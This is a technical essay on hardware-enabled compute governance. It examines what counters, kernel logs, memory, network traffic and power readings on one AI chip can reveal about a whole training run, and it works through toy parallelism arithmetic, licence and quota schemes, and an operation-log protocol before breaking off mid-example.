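# What a single AI chip can observe about the training run it belongs to

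## How a training run is spread across chips, and what treaties would limit

AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Most of their work is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Several proposed international agreements on AI would cap the computation a developer may put into a single model, and some would have the chips automatically detect and stop forbidden training.

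A treaty might ban any training run (the whole computation that produces a model) of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A single chip in a data centre multiplies a 400 × 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 × 500 matrix, passes on the result and starts the next multiplication. Whether it is taking part in a violation depends on how many other chips are working on the same model, how long they have been working on it, and whether they are training a model at all, since the same multiplication occurs when a finished model answers a question. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring chips under such rules, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

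### The hardware around the chip

An AI chip works on data in its high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. During training, this memory holds intermediate results and some or all of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters). The developer's program runs on an ordinary processor, the host CPU, which loads data and sends the AI chip a stream of kernels, small routines such as a matrix multiplication. The chip therefore receives its instructions piece by piece, and they need not include any description of the whole program's purpose.

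Chips inside one server or rack exchange data over fast direct links, which Nvidia calls NVLink. Traffic to the rest of the cluster goes through a network card. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes Nvidia's NVL72, a machine that fills one or two racks. Each tray holds four AI chips, two CPUs and four network cards. Nine switches connect the machine's 72 chips. A back-end network connects NVL72s to each other, and a separate front-end network connects them to the internet and to storage, where developers keep saved copies of the weights.

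Large models do not fit on one chip. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than the memory of ten H100s, and training requires storing other data too. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta trained this model on 16,000 H100s, and that the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on only 2,048 chips. The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a run will use, and a faulty machine may drop out halfway.

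### Dividing one model among sixteen chips

A neural network consists of layers, and in the simplest case each layer is a matrix of weights. In the forward pass, the network multiplies its input by the first matrix, applies a simple function to the result, and repeats this with each later matrix. The intermediate results are called activations. In training, the program then compares the final output with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass produces a list of changes called the gradient. A training step consists of one forward pass, one backward pass and one update of the weights, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

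Suppose a toy model has four layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or four million weights in all. Each training step uses 800 examples, and each example is a row of 1,000 numbers. A developer can divide this work among chips in three ways.

Data parallelism copies the whole model onto each chip and splits the training examples between the chips. With two chips, each holds all four million weights and processes 400 examples. The chips then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same update, which keeps the two copies identical.

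Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. In a four-layer model on four chips, each chip holds one layer. The first chip multiplies the examples by its million weights and sends the activations to the second, which does the same and sends the result on. The fourth compares the output with the correct answers, and the gradients pass back from chip to chip. In a language model the correct answers are the next words of the same text, so the first and last chips both handle the training text in encoded form. The two middle chips handle only activations and gradients.

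Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across chips. For example, two chips might each hold 500 columns of a 1,000-column weight matrix. Each multiplies the same input by its half, and the chips then combine their results because the next layer needs both. They have to exchange data this way at every layer of every step, so developers usually connect them with the fast links inside one server or rack.

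Large runs usually combine all three methods. With two copies of the toy model, four pipeline stages and two halves per layer, the developer needs sixteen chips. Each chip holds 500,000 weights, one eighth of the model, which are called its weight shard. Four of the sixteen chips receive the examples, four others receive the correct answers, and the remaining eight receive neither.

The multiplication at the start of this section is one chip's share of one forward pass in this example. It multiplies a 400 by 1,000 matrix, with one row per example, by a 1,000 by 500 matrix of weights. Each of the 200,000 entries in the result takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 400 million operations. The backward pass adds roughly two more multiplications of the same size, so the chip performs about 1.2 billion operations per step, and all sixteen chips together perform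 about 19 billion. After a million steps, a counter on one chip would read 1.2 × 10¹⁵, while the whole run would have used 1.9 × 10¹⁶. The factor of sixteen comes from how the developer divided the run, and it can't be found in the chip's own matrices.

### Training, inference and the work in between

In pre-training, developers start from random weights and adjust them on a very large body of data, mostly text for language models. Post-training is any later training, for instance on examples of helpful answers. Inference is the use of a model whose weights no longer change, so the chips run only forward passes. Shavit notes that inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, so people can run some trained models on consumer hardware.

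Reinforcement learning, now a common part of post-training, combines training and inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, which is inference. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and a training step then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can use one group of chips to produce the attempts and another to update the weights. Chips in the first group then contribute to a training run while doing the same work as chips that serve paying customers.

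Compute in all of these stages is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into a model, and it can depend heavily on the rule for which operations count. The rule has to specify, for example, whether to include the attempts in reinforcement learning. It also has to account for number formats, since chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes counting either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in the 16-bit format, whichever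 is higher.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law or treaty imposes a duty or a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that drafters can set the threshold as a total in FLOP or as a speed in FLOP/s. These are very different requirements for a device on a chip, because a chip's speed is a fixed property that its maker publishes, while the total accumulates over time across many chips.

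### What the proposed rules would limit

The simplest rule is a cap on total training compute. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and put runs above 10²² FLOP under supervision. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so some existing models already exceed the cap. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. At that speed, a single chip would need 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while Meta's 16,000 chips would need under 18 hours. One chip therefore could not plausibly come near the cap on its own, and any violation would involve many chips.

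For that reason, some proposals also limit the size of the group. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. They treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. The limit is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²², so the limit protects the highest threshold much better than the lowest. Koopmanschap and Barten found restrictions on the speed or delay of connections in five of the eight proposals. Such restrictions are appealing for automatic checking because they concern a chip's current connections, which a device on the chip can partly observe.

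Other rules concern how models are trained. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Shavit lists possible rules on the content of the training data (such as whether it contains code for cyberattacks), the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities. He also considers combinations, such as a limit on test scores that applies only to models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Checking these rules requires interpreting the computation as well as counting its operations.

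Finally, a treaty may permit some uses of AI chips. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI models while the ban on large training runs is in force, so they write that monitoring starts with determining whether chips are doing inference or training. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would require an authority to approve some training in advance. An approved run and an unapproved one can be the same computation, so a chip could tell them apart only if the authority issued some kind of token that the chip can check.

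### Reporting a violation and stopping one

Ansari (2026) surveys 20 technical mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and observes that the current compute rules he reviewed, including the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Hardware could improve on this without restricting what the chip does. A device would measure the chip's activity and issue a statement that outsiders can trust, and a government or an international body would decide how to respond.

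Automatic enforcement removes that last step. The device slows or halts the chip when it detects a specified condition. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button", offers the clearest example, a tamper-proof FLOP cap that halts a training run when it is about to exceed its authorised compute. Licensing lies somewhere in between, because people decide whether to grant the licence and the chip carries out their decision. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that operate only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence.

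Enforcement requires more accurate measurement than reporting does. If a report is wrong, an inspector can investigate and clear the developer. A wrong halt interrupts a lawful run, possibly across thousands of chips, and a missed violation proceeds without anyone investigating. The two also need different physical protection. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verification that tampering leaves visible traces, but for guarantees about future use they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the checks. Unlike reporting, however, enforcement can constrain a party that does not mind getting caught.

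### Attestation and the guarantee processor

Both approaches need a way for a distrustful outsider to verify what a device reports. The standard technique is attestation, which relies on a secret key held in the device's hardware. At startup, the device computes a hash of the software it has loaded (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software) and signs the hash with the key. An outsider can then confirm that the signature came from a genuine device and compare the hash with that of the approved software. Petrie and Aarne describe existing efforts to extend such signatures to the data and code that a developer loads during training, which gives an auditor a credible record of the job. They add that a signed record does not stop the developer from running other software instead.

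The more ambitious design is the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second, much smaller processor next to the AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The design would be open so that rival states could check it for hidden functions. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions that pass in and out, and could exchange signed messages with the guarantee processors of other chips. It could simply certify claims such as "this model took less than a given number of FLOP". It could also enforce rules by blocking operations. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner or a group of states would control those rules. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could check every rule on the device itself, as originally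 intended.

No such system is in commercial use. In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip counting of operations as "requires R&D", his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years.

It is still unclear whether anyone can build an enclosure that holds up against a determined state, and O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering among the main unsolved problems. To separate that question from what a chip can observe, we can assume that nobody has tampered with the chip: its counters are accurate, its keys are secret, its clock is right and its guarantee processor runs the approved software. If even this chip cannot establish some fact about a training run, better tamper resistance will not help. The owner still chooses which programs the chip runs, which other chips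 it is connected to, and how a model is divided among them.

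## What one chip can record, and what those records leave open

Even an untampered chip can report only what comes from its local record, meaning whatever the chip or an attached guarantee processor can measure about the chip's own activity and messages. Petrie and Aarne list five sources for this record: performance counters, instructions, memory, network traffic and power. They also want the guarantee processor to have a reliable clock and secret keys, which add the time and the device's identity to the record.

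### Counters and instructions

Performance counters are circuits that tally events inside the chip. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists those available since the H100's generation, which cover the mix of number formats, the use of the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices), and traffic to the CPU and to other chips. Reading them adds little overhead. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for its data-centre monitoring tool, gives a default of one reading per second and a maximum of ten.

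Each reading is an average over its sampling interval. Tensor activity, the closest thing to a FLOP count, is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. A value of 0.2 may mean that a fifth of the chip's processing blocks were busy the whole time, or that all of them were busy for a fifth of it. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the toy chip from the previous section would finish a training step in about 1.2 microseconds, so one reading per second would average over some 800,000 steps. In the manual's example, a load generator multiplies matrices only to keep the chip busy. The chip performs roughly 253 trillion operations per second, and tensor activity settles at about 0.93, a reading that a chip training a model could also give.

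To get a total from these fractions, a device must multiply them by the chip's top speed and the elapsed time, separately for each number format. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor-core counters for 16-bit, 8-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer work. A device could therefore apply the 16-bit conversion rule that Scher and colleagues propose.

Today's counters were built to help engineers find slow code, which limits their use as records of a training run. On some chips the monitoring tool can't read every counter at once, so it switches between groups of counters and estimates the readings it misses, and at high sampling rates it returns zeroes. An administrator can pause collection, after which the readings are blank. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can also reset the counters, and propose "secure meters" that the owner cannot reset. Ansari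 considers existing counters the cheapest basis for on-chip metering but the weakest against an adversary.

More detailed measurement adds more overhead. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the number and type of measurements significantly affect the overhead. To count individual instructions, a separate NVIDIA tool has to patch the developer's kernels with its own counting code. If the tool samples the running program too often, its buffer overflows and it loses data.

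A log of the kernels is a better source. An instruction to multiply a 400 × 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 × 500 matrix determines the exact number of operations, with no averaging. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip receives about ten kernels per second and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one, which comes to less than a gigabyte per day. The log matches the work done only if the chip carries out the instructions it receives. To test this, the guarantee processor could redo a randomly chosen part of the work and compare results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100.

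### Memory and messages

The chip's memory is the most informative source because it holds the chip's weight shard, activations and gradients. Petrie and Aarne expect that access to it would let a device check claims about a model's architecture and take snapshots for auditors. Copying an H100's 80 gigabytes over its 128-gigabyte-per-second link to the CPU takes about 0.6 seconds, so snapshots are practical. Continuously recording memory traffic is not, because the chip and its memory exchange around 3 terabytes per second, or some 260 petabytes per day.

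A plug-in device could read the memory directly, bypassing the developer's program, but Petrie and Aarne see two problems. A sophisticated attacker might falsify the readings as they pass through several components, and the current version of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the chip processes it, blocks third-party devices from reading the memory this way. Even an accurate copy would contain only unlabelled numbers, such as a block of 500,000 weights with no description of the model's purpose.

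Network traffic shows which other devices the chip works with. Under Petrie and Aarne's design, the developer declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then encrypts its outgoing traffic with a fresh key and gives that key only to approved recipients. This produces a reliable list of the chip's direct partners. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast direct links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting traffic to the CPU about 0.5%.

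The device's location determines how complete this record is. A guarantee processor in the network card handles traffic to the wider cluster but not the NVLink traffic among the 72 chips of an NVL72. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a host CPU may have no information about the cluster's overall layout.

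### Power, time and identity

Power draw is hard to falsify without physically modifying the machine, and a meter can record it without the cooperation of the chip's software. Petrie and Aarne value it mainly as a cross-check, since a developer would have to keep a false account consistent across several independent sources. An existing prototype of their design uses high-resolution power measurements. Energy use shows how busy the hardware was, but not which calculations it was running.

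The same is true of clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues, citing earlier work by Petrie, describe them as a good single quantity to meter because they are easy to track and hard to manipulate. A cycle count gives an upper bound on the operations performed. In an hour, an H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations, and it may have performed far fewer. A cycle count also differs from a real-time clock, which keeps the date and time and needs a power source when the chip is off.

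The chip signs its measurements with its attestation key, and a public registry of the matching keys identifies the device that signed them. Identity and timing together give a rough location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is uninformative because the network may have caused the delay.

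### Two runs with the same record

Suppose all of these instruments work perfectly. There is still a limit on what a device can conclude from them.

Let a situation *w* be everything that matters to the treaty: all the chips in use, their programs and data, and any earlier runs whose results they use. Let *r*(*w*) be the record that *w* leaves on one particular chip. The chip can decide whether a property holds only if any two situations with the same record, *r*(*w*) = *r*(*v*), either both have the property or both lack it.

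Whatever program the device runs, its verdict depends only on the record. If a violation and a lawful run leave the same record, the device gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Randomizing the verdict doesn't solve this. If the device raises an alarm with probability *p*, it misses the violation with probability 1 − *p* and halts the lawful run with probability *p*, so at least one of these error rates is one half or more. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could review the logs for disguised workloads. This may well catch careless evasion, but it cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the record.

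The argument concerns certainty, so a device's records may still support a good guess if one of the two situations is rare in practice or expensive to arrange. It also depends on which situations are possible, so an ambiguous record may become conclusive if other rules or hardware prevent some of them.

The toy run in the previous section used two copies of a model, each spread over eight chips. A developer could instead train 20,000 copies on 160,000 chips. Each chip would still multiply matrices of the same size, and after a million steps its counter would still read 1.2 × 10¹⁵. But the run's total would be 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations instead of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

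The copies have to average their gradients, and some methods reveal how many copies there are, for instance through the number of messages. The developer can avoid this by having network switches or ordinary servers do the averaging, so that each chip sends one gradient and receives one average regardless of the number of copies. An average over 20,000 copies will usually be less noisy than an average over two, but the noise also depends on the training examples and how many each copy processed, so the same numbers could have come from a run of either size. Petrie and Aarne note more generally that each chip, viewed in isolation, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication.

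The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a lower cap for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, so a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is allowed if it starts from random weights but not if it starts from an existing model. The chip does the same multiplications in both cases, and only the numbers it loads at the start differ.

A device with access to memory could probably tell random weights from trained ones. But loading trained weights is routine, because a developer whose run crashes resumes it from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from yesterday's stage of the same run and one from last year's run in a different data centre both arrive from storage as partly trained weights in the same format. Switching the chip off and on clears its memory but doesn't affect what the developer loads next. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could present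 the parts of one large run as several unrelated runs, each below the limit. To rule this out, the weights would have to arrive with a trustworthy history, such as a log of the operations that earlier chips performed on them.

A chip's counters and kernel log can be identical whether it trains on permitted or forbidden data. Suppose a treaty bans training on code for cyberattacks. The toy chip's input is a 400 × 1,000 matrix whether its rows encode recipes or attack code, and the chip performs the same operations in the same order. Eight of the sixteen chips in the toy run receive only activations and gradients. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify a dataset when only some of the chips handle it.

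The chips that load the examples do hold different numbers in the two cases. To read them, an inspector would need the developer's encoding, and would then have to judge whether the text is forbidden. A partial solution is to make that judgement in advance. Petrie and Aarne describe an auditor who inspects a dataset to confirm that it is human-written and does not conceal results from another run, then signs its hash. The same method would work for other rules on content. The chip can then check whether incoming data matches a signed hash, but it still relies on the auditor to judge whether the data is acceptable.

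### Results from distributed computing

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty long before AI chips, in networks of machines that communicate only by messages. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Leslie Lamport defined one event as having "happened before" another if both occurred on the same machine in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If no chain connects two events, neither can have influenced the other.

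This precisely defines the compute behind a model. An operation counts if a chain of messages leads from it to the final weights. Most links in that chain are between other machines. Lamport also described how such a record can get the order of events wrong. Someone enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The system may put the second request first because the phone call was not one of its messages. A checkpoint carried to another cluster on a disk would be missing from the record in the same way.

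*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how machines can combine their records without stopping. One machine saves its own state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing links. Every other machine does the same when its first marker arrives, and also notes any messages that were still in transit. The combined record may not match any single moment, but it is a state the system could have passed through, so it can be used to detect any property that stays true once it becomes true. "More than 10²⁵ operations have gone into this model" is such a property, so a group of chips could in principle detect it. The combined record is incomplete if any machine involved does not take part.

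In *What Can Be Computed Locally?* (1995), Moni Naor and Larry Stockmeyer asked which problems the machines in a network can solve if each exchanges information only with machines within a fixed number of links. They focused on problems whose solutions are easy to check locally. For example, if directly linked machines must have different colours, each machine can compare its colour with its neighbours' colours, and at least one machine will find any mistake.

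Individual chips can check a rule that chips may connect only to authorised chips, because any forbidden connection has a chip at one end that can detect it. They cannot check a cap on total compute in the same way. If machines are arranged in a ring and each exchanges information with the three machines on either side, a machine's surroundings can be exactly the same in a ring of a thousand as in a ring of a million, so it cannot work out the total.

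### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another worry is that automatic enforcement may be hopeless because nobody can build a perfect checker of programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all computable functions or for none.

The theorem only rules out a checker that is always right about every possible program. A useful checker can approve the programs it is able to analyse and refuse the rest. A treaty could also restrict which programs are allowed. Petrie and Aarne consider a software framework that makes developers declare their computations in advance and doesn't let them write loops that depend on the data. This suits work such as a fixed number of inference steps through a dense network, where every input takes the same path, but not a "mixture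 of experts" model, which sends each piece of data to different parts of the network depending on its content.

A device can enforce a limit on operations without predicting what a program will do. To find out whether a program will use more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, the device can run it, count its operations, and stop it at the limit. A program stuck in a loop that performs no arithmetic never exceeds the limit.

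Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how much Rice's theorem matters for work on AI chips, and they note that logging avoids the problem. The log contains the operations that were performed, so the device doesn't have to work out which branch a program would take. But a log written afterwards cannot prevent a forbidden operation, so for enforcement the device would have to approve each operation before it runs.

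Logging doesn't help with the three pairs above, because the missing facts are about other chips, earlier runs and the meaning of the data, and a complete log of one chip's operations doesn't contain them. Rice's theorem concerns a different problem, the difficulty of predicting a program's behaviour even when the whole program is available.

### Dividing the threshold among chips

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip needs 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold. An alarm set to trigger when a chip's own counter reaches that threshold would therefore, in practice, never go off.

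Setting a smaller limit on each chip can still cap the total. If there are *N* chips and each stops permanently after 10²⁵/*N* operations, together they cannot exceed 10²⁵, however the developer divides the work. Each chip only has to check its own counter. The table below shows how long each chip could run at full speed before reaching its limit.

| Number of chips | Quota per chip (FLOP) | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
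|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 20 years |
| 2,048 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 57 days |
| 16,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁹ | 2.8 hours |

With a million chips, the guarantee would make them nearly useless, because each chip would have to stop after 2.8 hours, even if it had only been answering customers' questions. Exempting inference would require the chip to recognise inference reliably, and would also exempt the inference stage of reinforcement learning.

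Refilling the quota weakens the guarantee. If each chip gets a new 2.8 hours every 90 days, the million chips are idle 99.9% of the time, but together they can perform another 10²⁵ operations in each period. A developer who saves the weights at the end of one period can continue training in the next.

The quota also depends on *N*, which no chip can measure. Someone has to count all the chips that could contribute, including any without a meter.

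### Meters and expiring allowances

A quota needs a counter that survives a power cut, since otherwise the owner could reset it to zero by switching the chip off. O'Gara and colleagues discuss how to build a "monotonic" counter, which can only go up. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out, so the chip can't write the count to it after every operation. They suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and including a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. For rare events, such as activating a licence, the chip could burn one tiny fuse each time.

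Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes counting down instead. Thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip would each control a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block holds a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases the allowance if the signature is genuine. Every authorised operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the function it controls.

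Because the chip counts down from a licensed allowance, a power cut does not weaken the authority's control. The allowance resets to zero, so the owner loses whatever was left, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing the old licence. A chip in an unknown location with no internet connection also stops once its allowance runs out. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to such a chip.

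Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Ansari sees this redundancy as the design's strength and the lack of a single protective boundary around the blocks as its weakness. A guarantee processor in one sealed enclosure would be easier to harden, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip's traffic.

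The length of each licence matters for enforcing a compute threshold. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, to restore communication after a network failure. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a chip performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, and a million chips perform 8.6 × 10²⁵. A single round of one-day licences for a million chips would therefore allow more than eight times the European threshold of 10²⁵. To enforce that threshold through expiry alone, the licences would have to expire within three hours, and the authority could never renew them.

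Owners can also stockpile allowances counted in operations for one large run. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock so that licences expire on a set date.

Each chip enforces its own allowance, but the authority has to make sure that the allowances used for any one model add up to less than the limit. To do that, it needs to know which chips are working together and what they have already contributed. Petrie leaves open how the authority would make its decisions, but suggests that future licences could permit computation only on specific model weights or approved workloads. A chip could then tell an approved run from an unapproved one by checking a signature.

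### Which rules one chip can check

With accurate instruments, a chip can determine whether it has performed more than a fixed number of operations, how many bytes it has sent over each link, and whether its software matches an approved hash. It can check whether a licence is valid for this device and whether incoming data matches a hash that an auditor has signed. It can also refuse to exchange data with any device outside an authorised list. If each of sixteen chips enforces the same list of sixteen, together they limit the directly connected group to those sixteen chips, but people can still carry checkpoints between groups.

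A chip's own record is not enough to determine how much compute a whole run has used, how many chips contributed to it, or whether its starting weights came from an earlier run. The chip's count of its own compute is a lower bound on the run's total, provided that all of its work went into that run. The record is also not enough to determine whether the chip's forward passes will serve customers or be used in another chip's training step. Other chips have already recorded most of the numbers missing for total compute, and could send them along with the data.

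## Counting a run's operations across chips while it proceeds

If every message between AI chips carried the sender's count of operations, the receiving chip could calculate how much computation went into the data it received. This would be reliable only if all data reaching a chip carried a count and nobody could forge the counts. Petrie and Aarne propose a device on the chip's data path to meet the first condition, and encrypted, authenticated traffic to meet the second.

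### The interlock

An interlock is a guarantee component that data and instructions must pass through to enter the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, suggested an early version in which instructions would pass through a compliance processor before the chip could load them.

An interlock handles the same bytes that the chip receives and can hold them back, whereas a sensor beside the data path may receive falsified readings. The interlock also needs little information about the chip's internal design, which should make it easier to adapt to new chips without much help from their makers.

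Petrie and Aarne list four possible places for the interlock: on the AI chip, on a small separate chip beside it, inside the high-bandwidth memory, or in a network relay or switch. An interlock closer to the processor has to keep up with more traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory and 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, while a current network card handles 100 gigabytes per second. In a lighter version, the interlock only reads a buffer on the data path, and other hardware does the encryption.

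They consider the network card the most promising part for outside engineers to modify, because operators can already replace it. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in NVL72 machines. The card misses traffic inside such a machine, so a card-based interlock would have to treat all 72 chips as one source and attach their combined count to anything that leaves the machine. That count may overstate the work behind a particular message, but it doesn't leave any of that work out.

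*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for network taps, which copy traffic without controlling it. Tapping the links of individual chips would be very difficult, while taps on servers or racks capture less of the traffic. The chips may also encrypt what they exchange, which would make the copied data unreadable. An interlock avoids this problem if it controls the encryption keys.

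### Forming an encrypted cluster

The reliable list of partners from the previous section depends on an exchange of keys. Each guarantee processor finds its own chip's recipients in the developer's declaration and obtains their public keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device can decrypt it.

The guarantee processor uses these public keys to encrypt its session key, the fresh key for its chip's outgoing traffic, separately for each approved recipient. The recipients decrypt it and load it into the hardware that handles incoming data. From then on, devices outside the group cannot read the traffic, and any message altered in transit fails an authentication check.

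Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because chips often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one recipient can then read that sender's traffic and forge messages from it. To limit forgery, the sender could occasionally sign a summary of its past traffic with its private key, which never leaves the device.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to obtain the public keys. In the first, each guarantee processor sends its list of recipients to an outside body, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval. The certificate can include limits on bandwidth or time. Because the body receives every chip's list, it can reconstruct the whole cluster and count its members before any work begins. A chip that receives a certificate can rely on the body's judgement, even though it contacts only a few other chips. Petrie and Aarne think requiring clusters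 to report themselves this way could be useful for international agreements.

In the second version, each guarantee processor looks up the keys in a table stored on the device. Nobody outside needs to know about the run, and it can start without a network connection to any authority. A chip can verify that each of its partners is a genuine device, but the developer's declaration is its only evidence about the rest of the cluster. Chips never compare their copies of the declaration under this protocol, so a developer could give different versions to different chips. In the toy run, a chip with a few genuine partners could not tell whether it belonged to a group of sixteen or 160,000.

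The table of all genuine keys would normally come from the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia already supports something similar for checking attestations on machines without an internet connection. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the production of these devices publish its own table, so that others can check that the tables agree. The 2024 memo suggested that local checks might remove the need for central chip registries, but this table is itself a kind of registry.

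Having network switches average the gradients can hide the number of copies of a model. Both versions also make this harder, because a switch can read the gradients only if it is a member of the cluster with its own guarantee processor, and it would then pass on the senders' counts as well.

If full encryption demands more computing power than the interlock has, Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching a signature to every block of data but making only some of the signatures genuine, in a secret random pattern shared by sender and receiver. If the receiver effectively checks one block in a hundred, an attacker who alters 500 blocks will escape detection less than 1% of the time. The operation counts could always have genuine signatures. However, the data would travel unencrypted, and an attacker who replaced only a few blocks might well go undetected, leaving a genuine count attached to substituted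 results.

Approving a cluster limits which chips work together, as does a chip design that permits fast links only within a fixed group. But approval doesn't show how many operations the chips perform, which depends on how long they run.

### The operation log

To count the operations, each interlock keeps an operation log, a table with one row for each source of work behind the data on its chip. The procedure has four steps:

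1. The operator switches the chip off, long enough for its memory to lose all data, and then on again.
2. The interlock generates a new session identity for the chip and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. When an interlock receives data, it adds any new sources to its own log. For sources already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

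If *L*(*s*) is the count for source *s* in the chip's log, and *M*(*s*) is the count for *s* in an incoming log, the fourth step replaces *L*(*s*) with max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)). The compute behind the chip's data is the sum of *L*(*s*) over all sources. Taking the higher value works because a session's count only goes up, so the higher of two reports about the same session is the later one and already includes the operations in the lower one.

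Clearing the memory ensures that a chip with a count of zero does not still hold the results of earlier work. The chip also needs a new identity, because other chips keep the highest count reported under each identity. If a chip performed 5,000 operations, restarted, and performed 3,000 more under its old identity, the other chips would record 5,000 operations instead of 8,000.

Petrie and Aarne use an example of two chips to explain why separate rows are needed. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With an operation log, B's message contains the rows "A: 2,000" and "B: 1,000". A already has the first row, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of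 3,000.

In this example, a running total would also give the right answer if A kept the higher of the two totals. That doesn't work in general, as adding a third chip shows. Suppose A sends its first result to both B and C, which then work separately.

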